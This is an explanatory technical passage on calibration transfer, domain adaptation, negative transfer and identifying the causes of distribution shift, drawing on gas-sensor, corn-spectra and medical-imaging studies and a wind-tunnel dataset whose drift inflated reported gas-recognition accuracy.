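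Converting the new detector's readings to the old detector's scale has the opposite effect and reduces λ from 3% to zero. Both operations match the distributions, but only the conversion of detector readings pairs inputs that have the same true value. Measuring the same samples on both instruments ensures this pairing.

### Calibration transfer

Suppose an engineer takes two gas samples to both detectors. On the first sample the old detector reads 4 and the new one 4.2. On the second they read 14 and 12.2. The line through these two points has a slope of (14 − 4) / (12.2 − 4.2) = 1.25 and an intercept of 4 − 1.25 × 4.2 = −1.25, so

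old reading = 1.25 × new reading − 1.25

A reading of 9 on the new detector converts to 10 on the old scale, so the plant can keep its alarm rule. If the relationship between the two detectors is a straight line, a third sample that reads 9 on the old detector should read 8.2 on the new one. A clearly different value would mean that the new detector's response is curved.

Engineers can convert a new detector's readings to match the old one's by measuring the same samples on both, without knowing the true concentrations. However, the conversion also copies the old detector's faults. If the old detector had lost half its gain before the comparison, the corrected new one would also report half the true concentration. An engineer should therefore calibrate the old detector first, or use reference samples of known concentration.

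A near-infrared spectrometer measures how much light a sample absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths, so it needs a matrix instead of a line. In direct standardisation, the engineer puts the readings of the shared samples into two tables, X_new and X_old, with one row per sample, and looks for a matrix F such that

X_new F ≈ X_old

The least-squares solution is F = X_new⁺ X_old, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for non-square matrices. Multiplying any later spectrum from the new instrument by F converts it to the form of the old model's training data. Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky (2020), in *Graph-based calibration transfer*, apply the method in reverse, converting the old calibration spectra to the form of the new instrument and then training a new model on them. *Modular Breath Analyzer (MBA)* applies direct standardisation to electronic noses.

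The choice of shared samples strongly affects the converted spectra. With 700 wavelengths, F has 490,000 entries, but ten samples supply only 7,000 equations. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest of the many solutions, so every converted spectrum is a weighted sum of the shared samples' spectra. If the shared samples are three pieces of glass, a converted corn spectrum is a mixture of three glass spectra. Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky found that this made direct standardisation with glass useless for corn. Glass is still attractive because it is stable, whereas corn and other foods can change between measurements.

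The alternative method leaves the spectra unchanged and changes how the model is built. The model combines the wavelengths into a few weighted sums that predict the quantity of interest, and training penalises any sum that gives different values for the same piece of glass on the two instruments. The glass does not have to resemble corn, because it is used only to identify which combinations to avoid. The method worked with one or two sums but not with three, because after two the glass spectra contained no further information about how the instruments differ.

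### The corn benchmark

The standard test data for calibration transfer are spectra of 80 corn samples measured on three near-infrared spectrometers, named m5, mp5 and mp6. Each spectrum has 700 wavelengths, from 1,100 to 2,498 nanometres, and each sample also has laboratory values for moisture, oil, protein and starch. As Yan and colleagues point out, the data contain no drift over time, so any difference between the three sets of spectra comes from the instruments.

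Three studies moved a moisture model from m5 to mp6. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points of moisture. The figures for *When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) are square roots of the reported mean squared errors.

| Study | Used for the correction | Uncorrected | Corrected | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Unlabelled mp6 spectra | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 for a model trained on mp6 |
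| Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky | Three glass standards | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.20 for the m5 model on m5 |
| Ha and Chen | 36 labelled mp6 samples | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 for a model trained on 56 labelled mp6 samples |

The samples' moisture ranges only from 9.4% to 11.0%. A constant guess of 10.2% would never be wrong by more than 0.8 points, so it would be more accurate than an instrument with an uncorrected error of 1.43 points. The uncorrected errors differ so much between studies because the researchers used different regression models and test samples. The rows show how much each correction helped, but they are not a ranking of the methods.

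Yan and colleagues' correction for mp6 reduced the average error over all four quantities from 1.431 to 0.217, slightly better than the 0.228 of models trained on mp6 itself. For moisture, however, the corrected error was still 1.7 times that of a model trained on mp6. The benchmark is also unusually easy for methods that match distributions without labels, because the same 80 samples were measured on all three instruments, so the mixture of moisture levels is identical in source and target. A plant that receives a new harvest along with a new spectrometer cannot count on this match. Yan and colleagues also tuned their settings by cross-validation on training samples from all three instruments, which requires labels from the new one.

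*BDSER-InceptionNet*, a 2025 study, found that the best correction for a change of instrument depends on the material. It reports R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. For corn moisture on the mp5 instrument, direct standardisation scored 0.86. Piecewise direct standardisation, which estimates each wavelength from a few neighbouring ones, scored −0.25, and a slope-and-bias correction scored 0.23. On a set of pharmaceutical tablets, the piecewise method did better than direct standardisation, scoring 0.96 against 0.81, so a good result on one product is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

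### Spending a few labels well

Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky's correction needed no laboratory values from the new instrument. Ha and Chen studied how many are needed when the owner can obtain some, and their answer depends on how much has changed. A linear model of a spectrum has 700 coefficients, but if the new instrument alters the spectra in only a few ways, the old data can determine most of the model, and the new laboratory values are needed only to correct for those changes.

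Ha and Chen simulated such a change with 100 inputs, five directions of change and 100 labelled target samples, plus 100 more for tuning. They measured the squared error above that of the best possible linear model. Training only on the 100 target samples gave an error above 1,000, because a model with as many coefficients as samples fits the noise. Fine-tuning from a starting model suited to the simulated kind of change gave 0.28, close to the 0.17 from training on 2,000 labelled target samples. Fine-tuning from a starting model suited to a different kind of change gave 54.6. Since an owner rarely knows what kind of change has occurred, Ha and Chen propose fine-tuning from several starting models and keeping the one that does best on a small validation set, which gave 0.43 in the simulation.

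Unlabelled target data helped when predicting moisture from spectra because the quantity to predict causes the readings. If a new instrument changes how moisture shapes the spectrum, the change also affects the unlabelled spectra. When the inputs cause the answer, unlabelled inputs can show that P(X) has changed but contain no information about P(Y|X).

A model can also be trained on source and target data together. Ben-David and colleagues give the target error a weight of α and the source error a weight of 1 − α. They prove that this weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). If ½ d + λ is 14% and α is 0.8, the difference is at most 2.8 percentage points. Raising α lowers this bound but makes the result depend more on a few noisy target samples, so the best α is higher when the domains are further apart or the target sample is larger.

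### One test before use

Moving a model changes its data in one step, so the main check is an acceptance test before the model goes into use. The engineer freezes the model and its correction, collects labelled samples from the new equipment or domain, and compares the error with a limit set in advance. These samples must be separate from those used to fit the correction or choose between models, because otherwise the test would underestimate the error.

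If a model is 80% accurate on 400 labelled target samples, the standard error is 2 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 76% to 84%. The model passes if the required accuracy is 75%, but the result is inconclusive if the requirement is 78%, which is inside the interval. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would take about 1,540 samples. The overall accuracy can also hide a failure on a rare class. If only 20 of the 400 samples belong to that class, an accuracy of 80% on it has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 18 points.

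Tests of instrument changes are often much smaller. *From Benchtop to Handheld Systems*, a 2026 study that moved a model of butter quality from a laboratory spectrometer to other devices, used 20 samples measured on both instruments to fit the conversion, 50 to calibrate the model, 10 to update it and 19 for the final test. If errors follow a normal distribution, a typical error estimated from 19 or 20 samples is uncertain by roughly 30% either way. Nikzad-Langerodi and Sobieczky also tested on 20 samples, so their results of 0.21 and 0.20 are indistinguishable.

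After the acceptance test, the new setting needs only the ordinary checks for gradual change, with the test result as the new baseline. The engineer should also measure a few stable reference samples on the day of the test, because a new instrument starts ageing as soon as it is in use. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) distinguishes an immediate mismatch between training and clinical data from one that develops gradually. When later monitoring detects a change, the paper recommends re-evaluating the model on current data before deciding whether to retrain it.

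### Negative transfer

Transfer sometimes makes results on the target worse than they would be without it, which Pan and Yang call negative transfer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019), the risk depends on how relevant the source is to the target and how well the learning method can find the part of the source that carries over.

A transfer method that usually helps can still make predictions worse. In results listed by Pan and Yang for classifiers that judge whether product reviews are positive, an adaptation method improved accuracy for ten of twelve pairs of product types. It reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 68.6% when the classifier moved from kitchen goods to books, and from 77.2% to 75.8% when it moved from books to DVDs. On the corn data, one of the methods that Yan and colleagues compared reduced the moisture error on the mp5 spectrometer from 1.327 to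 0.539 but tripled the oil error from 0.107 to 0.322. The uncorrected model was already accurate for oil, so there was little room for improvement.

Label shift often weakens distribution matching, including on the electronic-nose data. Suppose half the source samples and 90% of the target samples are positive, and a method makes the two input distributions identical while keeping the source predictions perfect. The model then predicts "positive" for half the inputs in both domains, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general lower bound of this kind, under which closer matching increases the combined error on source and target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem where matching does worse than random guessing, although a model trained only on the source works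 well on the target.

Source data can also make predictions worse when no matching is used. Ha and Chen predicted the setting of the red light in a laboratory device that shines lights through polarisers onto sensors. In one experiment, a model trained on a single source setting had a mean squared error of 0.115 on the target, and pooling data from several source settings raised it to 43.9. Pre-training can similarly worsen predictions if the model learns a shortcut. Abdelsamea and colleagues describe pneumonia detectors that could rely on markers left by the imaging device, which don't indicate disease at another hospital.

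To detect negative transfer, an engineer needs labelled target samples to compare the adapted model with both the unadapted source model and a model trained only on the target labels. For a pre-trained network, the second comparison is with the same network trained from random starting weights. Ha and Chen's mango experiment shows why both comparisons are necessary. When they moved a model to a new variety, the unadapted model had a mean squared error of 1.208, and matching the source and target inputs without labels raised it to 1.689. A model trained only on 60 labelled target samples reached 0.652. Their method, which fine-tunes from several starting models, reached 0.642, well below the unadapted model's error but practically the same as that of the model trained without source data.

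The comparison should use the same test samples for every model. Suppose an adapted model is right on 80% of 400 samples and the unadapted one on 76%. If the two results came from separate sets of 400 samples, the 4-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points and could easily be chance. If both models were tested on the same samples, the difference would depend only on the samples that exactly one model gets right. If only the adapted model is right on 30 samples and only the unadapted one on 14, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, and the gain is probably real. If the counts were reversed, the result would be good evidence of negative transfer, and the plant should keep the unadapted model.

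## Can the data alone show which source is at work?

The tests described so far show whether data have changed and whether a model still works. Choosing a remedy also requires knowing the cause. Unlabelled readings can rule out some causes but often can't identify the actual one, because an ageing sensor and a real change in the air can produce exactly the same data.

### Two causes, one set of readings

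Suppose a gas detector's readings had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 last year, and now have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector's gain may have fallen from 1 to 0.5 while the air stayed the same, or every concentration may have halved while the detector kept working correctly. Both changes halve every reading, so they produce the same distribution. No statistical test or neural network can distinguish the two causes from these readings, however many there are, because its input is the same in both cases.

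The difference matters for safety because an alarm should sound above 10 ppm. If concentrations follow a normal distribution, half of all readings come from dangerous air if the sensor's gain has halved, compared with about one in 3.5 million if the gas concentration has halved.

If a detector's readings have halved, any gain and gas level that multiply to 0.5, as fractions of their former values, fit the readings equally well. A reference sample of 8 ppm resolves the ambiguity, because the detector reads 4 ppm if its gain has halved and 8 ppm if its gain is unchanged. If it reads 6.4 ppm, the gain is 0.8 and the gas has fallen to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of its former level.

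The readings rule out some causes. If the baseline had fallen by 5 in unchanged air, the mean would be 5 but the standard deviation would still be 2.

The same ambiguity arises when comparing places or devices. If one site's readings are half another's, it may have half the gas or a detector with half the gain. Knowing the index narrows the list of causes but rarely leaves only one.

### What no method can do without labels

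Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this result for classifiers that learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Researchers usually justify such methods with one or more of three assumptions: source and target inputs have similar distributions, so the divergence d in the earlier bound is small; a single model does well on both domains, so λ is small; and covariate shift holds. The paper proves that covariate shift is not enough even when combined with either one of the others.

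The proof constructs two targets that look the same to the learner. Suppose all source readings are odd numbers, all target readings are even numbers over the same range, and the right answer for every odd reading is "no". The right answer for every even reading is "no" in one target and "yes" in the other. Covariate shift holds in both targets, because the source and target share no readings, so no reading can have two different answers. The input distributions are similar, since any long interval contains about the same share of the source readings as of the target readings. But any prediction for an even reading is right in one target and wrong in the other, so a model's error rates on the two targets add up to 100%. Therefore, for any method and any amount of data, the error on at least one of the two targets is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

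For most instruments, neighbouring readings normally have similar answers, but this is a further assumption. It amounts to assuming that one simple rule fits both domains, which means that λ is small.

If λ is small but the inputs differ, the result can depend entirely on the choice of method. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" except between 0.7 and 0.9. The model must answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. The best threshold on the source is 0.7, which is wrong only between 0.9 and 1, and therefore wrong on every target input. Re-weighting the source data to match the target counts only the examples between 0.9 and 1, so the resulting model correctly answers "yes" there.

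If the target follows the same rule as the source, the re-weighted model is right on every target input and the plain one is wrong on every target input. If the right answer is "no" for every target input, the results are reversed. The engineer has the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data in both cases, and λ is small in both (0.2 and 0.1).

The earlier bound shows that similar inputs and a small λ are together enough for transfer, without also assuming covariate shift. But measuring λ requires target labels. Bounds for regression, which predicts a number such as a concentration, have the same problem. Those in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) include a term for how much the source and target labelling rules disagree, which cannot be measured from unlabelled data.

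Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when strong assumptions make adaptation possible, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of those samples can be unlabelled target data, which are usually easy to collect. Unlabelled data are therefore useful once an assumption links them to the labels.

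### Assumptions that make an answer possible

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) explains that estimating the target error without target labels requires simplifying assumptions, such as covariate shift or label shift. In the opening example, an engineer who assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged will conclude that the amount of gas has halved, while one who assumes that the air is unchanged will conclude that the gain has halved. Both have the same readings, but the cause they infer depends on their assumption.

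Label shift works the same way. The warning light described earlier came on in 90% of the hours with a leak and 10% of the hours without one. If it now comes on in 26% of hours and those two rates are unchanged, the share of hours with a leak, p, satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26, so p is 20%. But if leaks still occur in only 1% of hours, the light must now come on in about 25% of the hours without one. The light's frequency alone therefore can't show whether leaks or false alarms have become more common.

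Richer inputs can show that label shift is not the whole explanation. Suppose a detector's readings cluster at 2 in clean air and at 8 in gas. Label shift can change the sizes of these clusters but cannot create a new one at 4, so if one appears, something else has changed. If only the sizes change, label shift is possible but not proven. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes an open problem: determining when a method can match the label frequencies of two domains without target labels.

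### Overlapping sensors and blind calibration

Even reference samples can mislead. A gas cylinder may have leaked, and a sample injected directly at the sensor does not reveal a clogged inlet. Many problems also have no equivalent of a reference sample, such as a change in a hospital's patients.

Other sensors in the same air are a possible substitute. If a neighbouring detector still has a mean reading of 10 while the first has fallen to 5, the first has probably aged. Stanković, Stanković and Johansson (2013) automate such comparisons with an algorithm that adjusts each sensor to bring its output closer to its neighbours', and prove that the sensors' gains and offsets converge to common values. However, if sulfur compounds have halved every detector's sensitivity, their readings will match at half the true concentration.

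*Blind calibration* corrects sensors without a known input and does not require neighbouring sensors to measure the same value. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) contrasts it with reference-based and semi-blind calibration. Balzano and Nowak's *Blind Calibration of Sensor Networks* (2007) showed that it can recover unknown gains from routine measurements if there are slightly more sensors than the signal requires.

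The method needs a rule that the true values always obey. Suppose three detectors stand at equal distances along a duct, and the concentration always changes evenly from one end to the other. The middle concentration is then the average of the other two:

s₁ − 2s₂ + s₃ = 0

Mathematically, the true values lie in a known subspace, because only two of the three can vary freely. Now suppose the detectors read 2, 2 and 6 at one moment and 8, 3 and 4 at another. Multiplying each detector's readings by an unknown correction k and applying the rule gives two equations:

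2k₁ − 4k₂ + 6k₃ = 0
8k₁ − 6k₂ + 4k₃ = 0

The equations determine only the ratio k₁ : k₂ : k₃ = 1 : 2 : 1, so the middle detector has half the gain of the others. Corrections of 1, 2 and 1 satisfy both equations, but so do 2, 4 and 2, which would mean that the outer detectors have lost half their gain and the middle one three quarters. The original ambiguity therefore remains for the network as a whole, although one reference sample at any of the three detectors would remove it.

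*Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks* (2018) describes this limit in general. Without a reference, blind calibration determines the parameters only up to a common factor and cannot recover the offsets. In the duct, the left side of the rule is −2 instead of 0 both when the middle detector reads 1 too high and when the two outer detectors each read 1 too low. *On the choice of reference in offset calibration* (2022) notes that engineers usually choose one or more sensors as the reference. The accuracy of those sensors then limits the accuracy of the results.

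Blind calibration also fails when the rule about the true values is wrong. Suppose a permanent leak beside the middle detector raises the concentration there to 1.5 times the average of the other two. The readings then match those of a detector whose gain is 50% too high, so calibration would remove the leak from the record. Some methods allow for an imperfectly known subspace, but they still need the true values to lie close to it.

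### Labels, records and the shape of the change

A few labels can directly test whether P(Y|X) has changed. Suppose a model errs on 5% of inputs if its sensor is sound and on 40% if the sensor has aged. An engineer labels ten new samples and concludes that the sensor has aged if the model gets two or more wrong. This test flags a sound sensor as aged about 9% of the time and misses an aged one about 5% of the time. Detecting a small loss of gain would take many more labels.

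The type of label also matters. The label "alarm due" is not enough to tell a halved gain from the lowered safety limit described earlier, but a laboratory value of 12 ppm at a reading of 6 shows that the detector reads low. Selectively collected labels are also misleading. If a plant sends air to the laboratory only after an alarm, it will rarely check a detector that has lost half its gain, because that detector will rarely raise an alarm.

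*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* suggests that when labels are scarce, training on them may be better than using them to tune a method that otherwise ignores them. But labels used for training cannot also serve as an independent test of what caused the distribution to change.

**Records of installation and servicing** are inexpensive and can date a change exactly. If the mean reading fell on the day a technician replaced the detector, the new detector is the likely cause. But if a plant replaces its detectors and upgrades its ventilation during the same shutdown, the dates cannot separate their effects. Records can also omit events such as software updates, and even a complete record does not show how each event affected the readings.

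**The shape of the change** over time is weaker evidence. Hinder and colleagues distinguish four shapes in the second part of their survey on concept drift (2024). A change is abrupt if the distribution switches at once, and incremental if it moves smoothly. In a gradual change, samples come from both the old and the new distribution in shifting proportions. In a recurring change, an old distribution returns, for example with the seasons. Sensor ageing usually causes incremental change and sensor replacement causes abrupt change, but a plant that replaces its detectors one by one produces a gradual change in its pooled readings.

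Suppose 90% of sensor faults and 30% of real changes in the air develop slowly, and the two causes are equally common. The probability that a sensor fault caused a slow decline is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, which is too uncertain to justify changing an alarm rule. The apparent speed of a change can also be misleading, because one exposure to a poisonous vapour can age a sensor suddenly, and a slow change looks abrupt if nobody took readings while it happened, as in the five-month gaps in the electronic-nose data.

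### Five kinds of shift in medical images

The distinction between a patient's actual anatomy (Z) and the image of it (X) is central to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019). The image is an imperfect measurement of Z, which nobody observes directly.

They first ask whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, and suggest a thought experiment to decide. If digitally editing the image could have changed the label, the image is the cause. A radiologist's outline of a tumour depends on the image, so predicting it is a *causal* task. A biopsy result would be the same however someone edited the photograph of the skin, so predicting it is an *anticausal* task, which works backwards from effect to cause. The answer determines which shifts are possible:

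| Shift | Task | What changes | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(Z), the patients' anatomy | Different ages or diets | Often none, if the training data cover the new patients |
| Annotation | Causal | P(Y\|X), the labelling | Trainees label instead of senior radiologists | New or recalibrated labels |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | P(Y), the frequency of the disease | More cases at one hospital | Re-weighting to the new frequency |
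| Manifestation | Anticausal | P(Z\|Y), how the disease affects the body | The disease changes the anatomy differently | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | Either | P(X\|Z), the measurement | New scanner, resolution or protocol | Image alignment and normalisation, or domain adaptation |

Several shifts can occur together. In one of the paper's examples, a model trains on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner. A hospital then uses the model with ordinary scanners and a different mix of patient ages, so both acquisition and population have shifted.

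In the gas example, Z is the true concentration and X the reading. A halved gain changes P(X|Z), which is acquisition shift, and halved concentrations change P(Z), as in population shift. The distribution of readings depends on both:

P(X) = Σ P(X|Z) P(Z), summed over all values of Z

Unlabelled data reveal only the left side, and different pairs of factors on the right can produce it.

The three sources do not correspond one to one with the five shifts. Sensor drift and new equipment both cause acquisition shift, because the taxonomy classifies differences between two domains regardless of how long the change took. Differences between federated clients can be any of the five. A hospital may therefore know which site its data came from without knowing which correction it needs.

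Castro and colleagues also distinguish biased selection from shifts. In biased selection, all the data come from one population but some cases never enter the training set. For example, doctors order a biopsy only when a skin lesion looks suspicious, so biopsy-labelled data do not represent lesions in general. Rejecting blurred images resembles acquisition shift, and selecting by diagnosis resembles prevalence shift. If selection depends on both image and diagnosis, it can create an association between them that does not exist in the population.

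They recommend that researchers first collect background information on patients, devices, protocols and labelling, then use it to draw a causal diagram. The diagram makes assumptions visible so that others can dispute them, but it doesn't prove them.

### Automatic shift identification

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) test how well an algorithm can identify the type of dataset shift without labels. Their method compares new images with a reference set and classifies any change as prevalence shift, covariate shift or both.

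The first step is to test for any change at all. One set of tests compares the outputs of the diagnostic model, and another compares general image features from a separate network trained without labels. Both are necessary because they are sensitive to different shifts. On 250 mammography exams, the output tests detected only 25% of scanner changes, while the feature tests detected at least 80% with every trained network. On chest X-rays, the output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. The output tests were much better than the feature tests at detecting changes in prevalence.

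If the method detects a change, it looks for the type:

1. It estimates the new frequency of the disease from the model's outputs.
2. It resamples the reference set to have that frequency.
3. It compares the image features again. If the difference is no longer significant, it reports prevalence shift.
4. If a difference remains, there is covariate shift. The method then compares the model's outputs. If these differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports both shifts, and otherwise covariate shift alone.

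For example, suppose 10% of the reference images show pneumonia, and the model's outputs suggest 30% of the new ones do. The method then draws a sample of the reference images in which 30% show pneumonia. If the new images still look different from this sample, the extra pneumonia cases cannot explain the whole change.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by changing the mix of diagnoses, patients, scanners or source datasets in the test set, and repeated each test 200 times. The method correctly identified prevalence shift an average of 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or source dataset, the average was 89% with 500 images (250 exams for mammography). With 1,000 images, it identified mixed shifts 85% of the time, ranging from 75% for combined gender and prevalence shift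 in one chest X-ray collection to 100% on the retinal images.

These results do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the method assumes that a disease looks the same in both sets unless the images show otherwise. (The paper defines prevalence shift as a change that leaves P(Y|X) the same, but the correction relies on P(X|Y) staying the same.) The method would therefore misidentify a fault that changes the data in the same way as a change in frequency. Suppose a detector reads 8 in gas and 2 in clean air, and the share of readings at 8 rises from 10% to 30%. Gas may have become more common, or a cleaning solvent may be making the detector read 8 in two ninths of the clean-air hours. The method would report prevalence shift in both cases.

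The paper acknowledges that the method cannot separate population shift from acquisition shift, since it counts both as covariate shift. This is the distinction that matters in the opening example. A scanner that changes how a disease looks can also change P(Y|X), so the result is not always covariate shift in the strict sense. The tests did not include annotation or manifestation shift. A change in labelling policy alone would leave the images unchanged, so no method that examines only images could detect it.

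### Locating and explaining a change

Other methods, known as *drift localisation*, identify the samples or regions affected by a change, which may suggest its cause. In the 2024 survey, Hinder and colleagues compared three such methods on an artificial stream of points in a square that shifts slightly along its diagonal. Points in the overlap between the old and new squares count as unaffected. They scored each method on how well it ranked affected points above unaffected ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

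The oldest method, which divides the space into boxes, did only slightly better than chance. A method based on nearest neighbours rarely reached 0.6. The best method used random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict whether a point came from before or after the change. But its performance fell sharply when the researchers rotated the data so that the features became correlated. They conclude that localisation is hard even on such simple data and needs many samples.

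Localisation is especially uninformative about an ageing sensor, because ageing alters every reading. It also uses only the readings and their times. In the opening example, these are the same whether the gain or the gas has halved, so any localisation method would mark the same readings in both cases.

*Drift explanation* describes the change in terms that people can understand. One approach trains a model to predict when a sample was collected, based on its content, then uses standard tools to find which features the model relies on. In a plant with 20 detectors, this might show a technician that only detector 7 has changed, but the technician would still have to check whether the detector is faulty or the air around it has changed. Hinder and colleagues describe most work in this area as very basic and call for studies with users.

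### Which variables would undo the change?

Komnick and colleagues explain drift more precisely with *drift-reversing interventions*. They look for a set of variables that, if controlled, would make today's data look like data from another time. An engineer may be able to carry out such an intervention, for example by controlling a valve or replacing a sensor.

Their method uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and includes time as a variable. They assume that nothing in the system affects time, so no arrows lead into it. If the graph is correct, the data change over time exactly when at least one arrow leads out of time. The variables these arrows reach are the children of time, and every drift-reversing set must include all of them. The children and all their direct and indirect causes, except time, always form such a set.

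Komnick and colleagues give the example of a lawn sprinkler that runs at certain hours and switches off when it rains. The ground is dry in the evening because the sprinkler is off. Turning it on in all weathers would make the ground wet, but the sprinkler would also run in the rain, which it never did before. A full reversal therefore has to control the weather as well as the sprinkler, unless the intervention can depend on the weather. In that case, changing the sprinkler's rule is enough. Komnick and colleagues prove in general that the children of time are the smallest set of variables whose rules have to change.

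In the graph for the gas example, an arrow leads from the true concentration to the reading. Sensor ageing adds an arrow from time to the reading, and better ventilation adds one from time to the concentration. An analyst who has both the true concentrations and the readings can tell these cases apart by comparing readings at the same true concentration, which is also how a reference sample test works. At 8 ppm, an aged sensor's reading falls from 8 to 4, while a sound sensor's stays at 8. If nobody recorded the true concentration, the graph contains only time and the reading, with an arrow from time to the reading in both cases, so the two cases look the same.

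The paper finds the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which infers causal links by testing whether variables are independent given others. The researchers ran experiments on artificial streams based on a census dataset with 13 features and a student dataset with 31. They changed the data partway through each stream, for example by making women more likely to work in technical jobs or enrolling girls in a support programme, and ran each of four scenarios ten times.

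The PC algorithm reconstructed the unaltered graphs poorly. It found 19 of 38 arrows correctly in the census data and 8 of 26 in the student data, where it reversed another 16. It was much better at finding what had changed. In the scenario about technical jobs, it identified occupation as a child of time in nine of ten runs. In the scenario about girls' support, it identified school support as the only child of time in all ten. When inflation changed three closely related financial variables at once, the algorithm linked all three to time in eight runs and missed one of them in the other two. It also had trouble directing the arrows between time and these variables.

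The experimental conditions made the cause easier to find. The researchers made each change themselves, the changes were abrupt, and the data included the affected variables. The researchers did not test sensor data, which usually lacks the true value of the quantity being measured.

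## What goes wrong when one source is treated as another?

The same data often fit several causes, so anyone who corrects a model usually has to assume one. A wrong assumption can be hard to notice, because the corrected readings look normal and test scores may even rise. In gas sensing, researchers have mistaken sensor ageing for a difference between gases, and automatic corrections for ageing can remove a real rise in gas or smoke.

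### Ageing that passed for gas recognition

Vergara and colleagues, who made the 36-month recordings, also published a wind-tunnel dataset in 2013 that became a standard test for gas recognition. They placed 72 metal-oxide sensors in a tunnel and released a gas upwind. They recorded every combination of ten gases, six distances, three wind speeds and five heater voltages 20 times, for a total of 18,000 recordings over 16 months. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, and the gas entered the tunnel after 20 seconds.

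*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, by Nik Dennler and others, reconstructs the order of the experiments from the recording times in the file names. Vergara's team had measured the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one recording to the next. The sensors' baselines drifted between batches, so the baseline differed from gas to gas.

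Suppose a laboratory measures gas A in January, when the sensor's baseline is 2, and gas B in June, when it is 3. A rule that outputs "A" below 2.5 and "B" above it is right for every recording, even if its only input is the sensor's reading in clean air. Randomly dividing the recordings into training and test sets does not reveal the problem, because both sets contain January's A and June's B. But if the baseline is 3.2 in July, the rule outputs "B" for everything, including clean air.

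To test for this, the researchers trained a support vector machine on 80% of the recordings from one sensor module and tested it on the rest. It identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time using only the first 0.1 seconds of each recording, almost 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Its accuracy was 100% from 40 seconds on, which would look like excellent gas recognition to anyone who didn't know the earlier result.

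Subtracting the baseline, the usual remedy, did not solve the problem. After the researchers subtracted the first 0.1 seconds of each recording, accuracy started at chance but was clearly above it at 5 seconds. The baseline also moves slightly within each recording, and this movement differed between batches.

To get a cleaner subset, they then kept only methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara's team had measured close together in time. They also left out the sensor that drifted most and used a module that had drifted less. On the raw readings, accuracy was about 75% before the gas arrived and barely rose afterwards. With the baseline removed, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33.3% until the gas arrived, then rose to slightly above 60%.

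Distinguishing three gases should be easier than distinguishing ten, so the fall from 100% to about 60% suggests that much of the original accuracy came from drift. But the 60% may understate what the sensors can do, because the module stood slightly to the side of the gas plume and probably received less gas.

The researchers counted 17 publications that might have overestimated their accuracy because of this flaw, and the count rose to 18 in the published version of the paper. Studies that use the same recordings to estimate the distance to a gas source are not affected, because they rely on rapid fluctuations in the air and do not try to identify the gas. The researchers recommend presenting gases in random order and measuring a reference gas at short intervals. If a random order is impractical, a laboratory can record several batches of every gas at different times and test the model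 on batches kept out of training.

### Later uses of the wind-tunnel data

One of the affected studies is a 2020 paper by Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland on a network modelled on the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. They trained it on one sample of each gas and tested it on copies of those samples with many values replaced by noise. Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker, three of the researchers who found the flaw, repeated the experiment in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2023), using readings from 15 seconds into each recording, before the gas was released. The network "recognised" toluene as well as it had with readings from 90 seconds. When they trained it on one recording of a gas and tested it on another recording of the same gas, it failed when noise was added. With the baseline subtracted, it failed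 even without noise.

In their reply to this critique, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) agree that the dataset has the flaw but argue that it does not affect their findings. They had taken a single sample per gas, and the network's task was to restore a corrupted pattern. They attribute the failure on separate recordings to the layout of the sensors, which were spread across the tunnel and received very different concentrations each time.

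The first argument explains why the test at 15 seconds succeeded. A network that restores stored patterns can restore ten different baselines as easily as ten different gas responses. But for the same reason, the experiment is not evidence that the network can identify a gas. The reply is more convincing on a separate point. Dennler and colleagues had matched the network's results with an eight-line program that looks for the stored sample with the most identical values. Moyal and colleagues found that this program labelled all 100 random inputs as known gases and failed on every test sample when they added 1 to each stored value.

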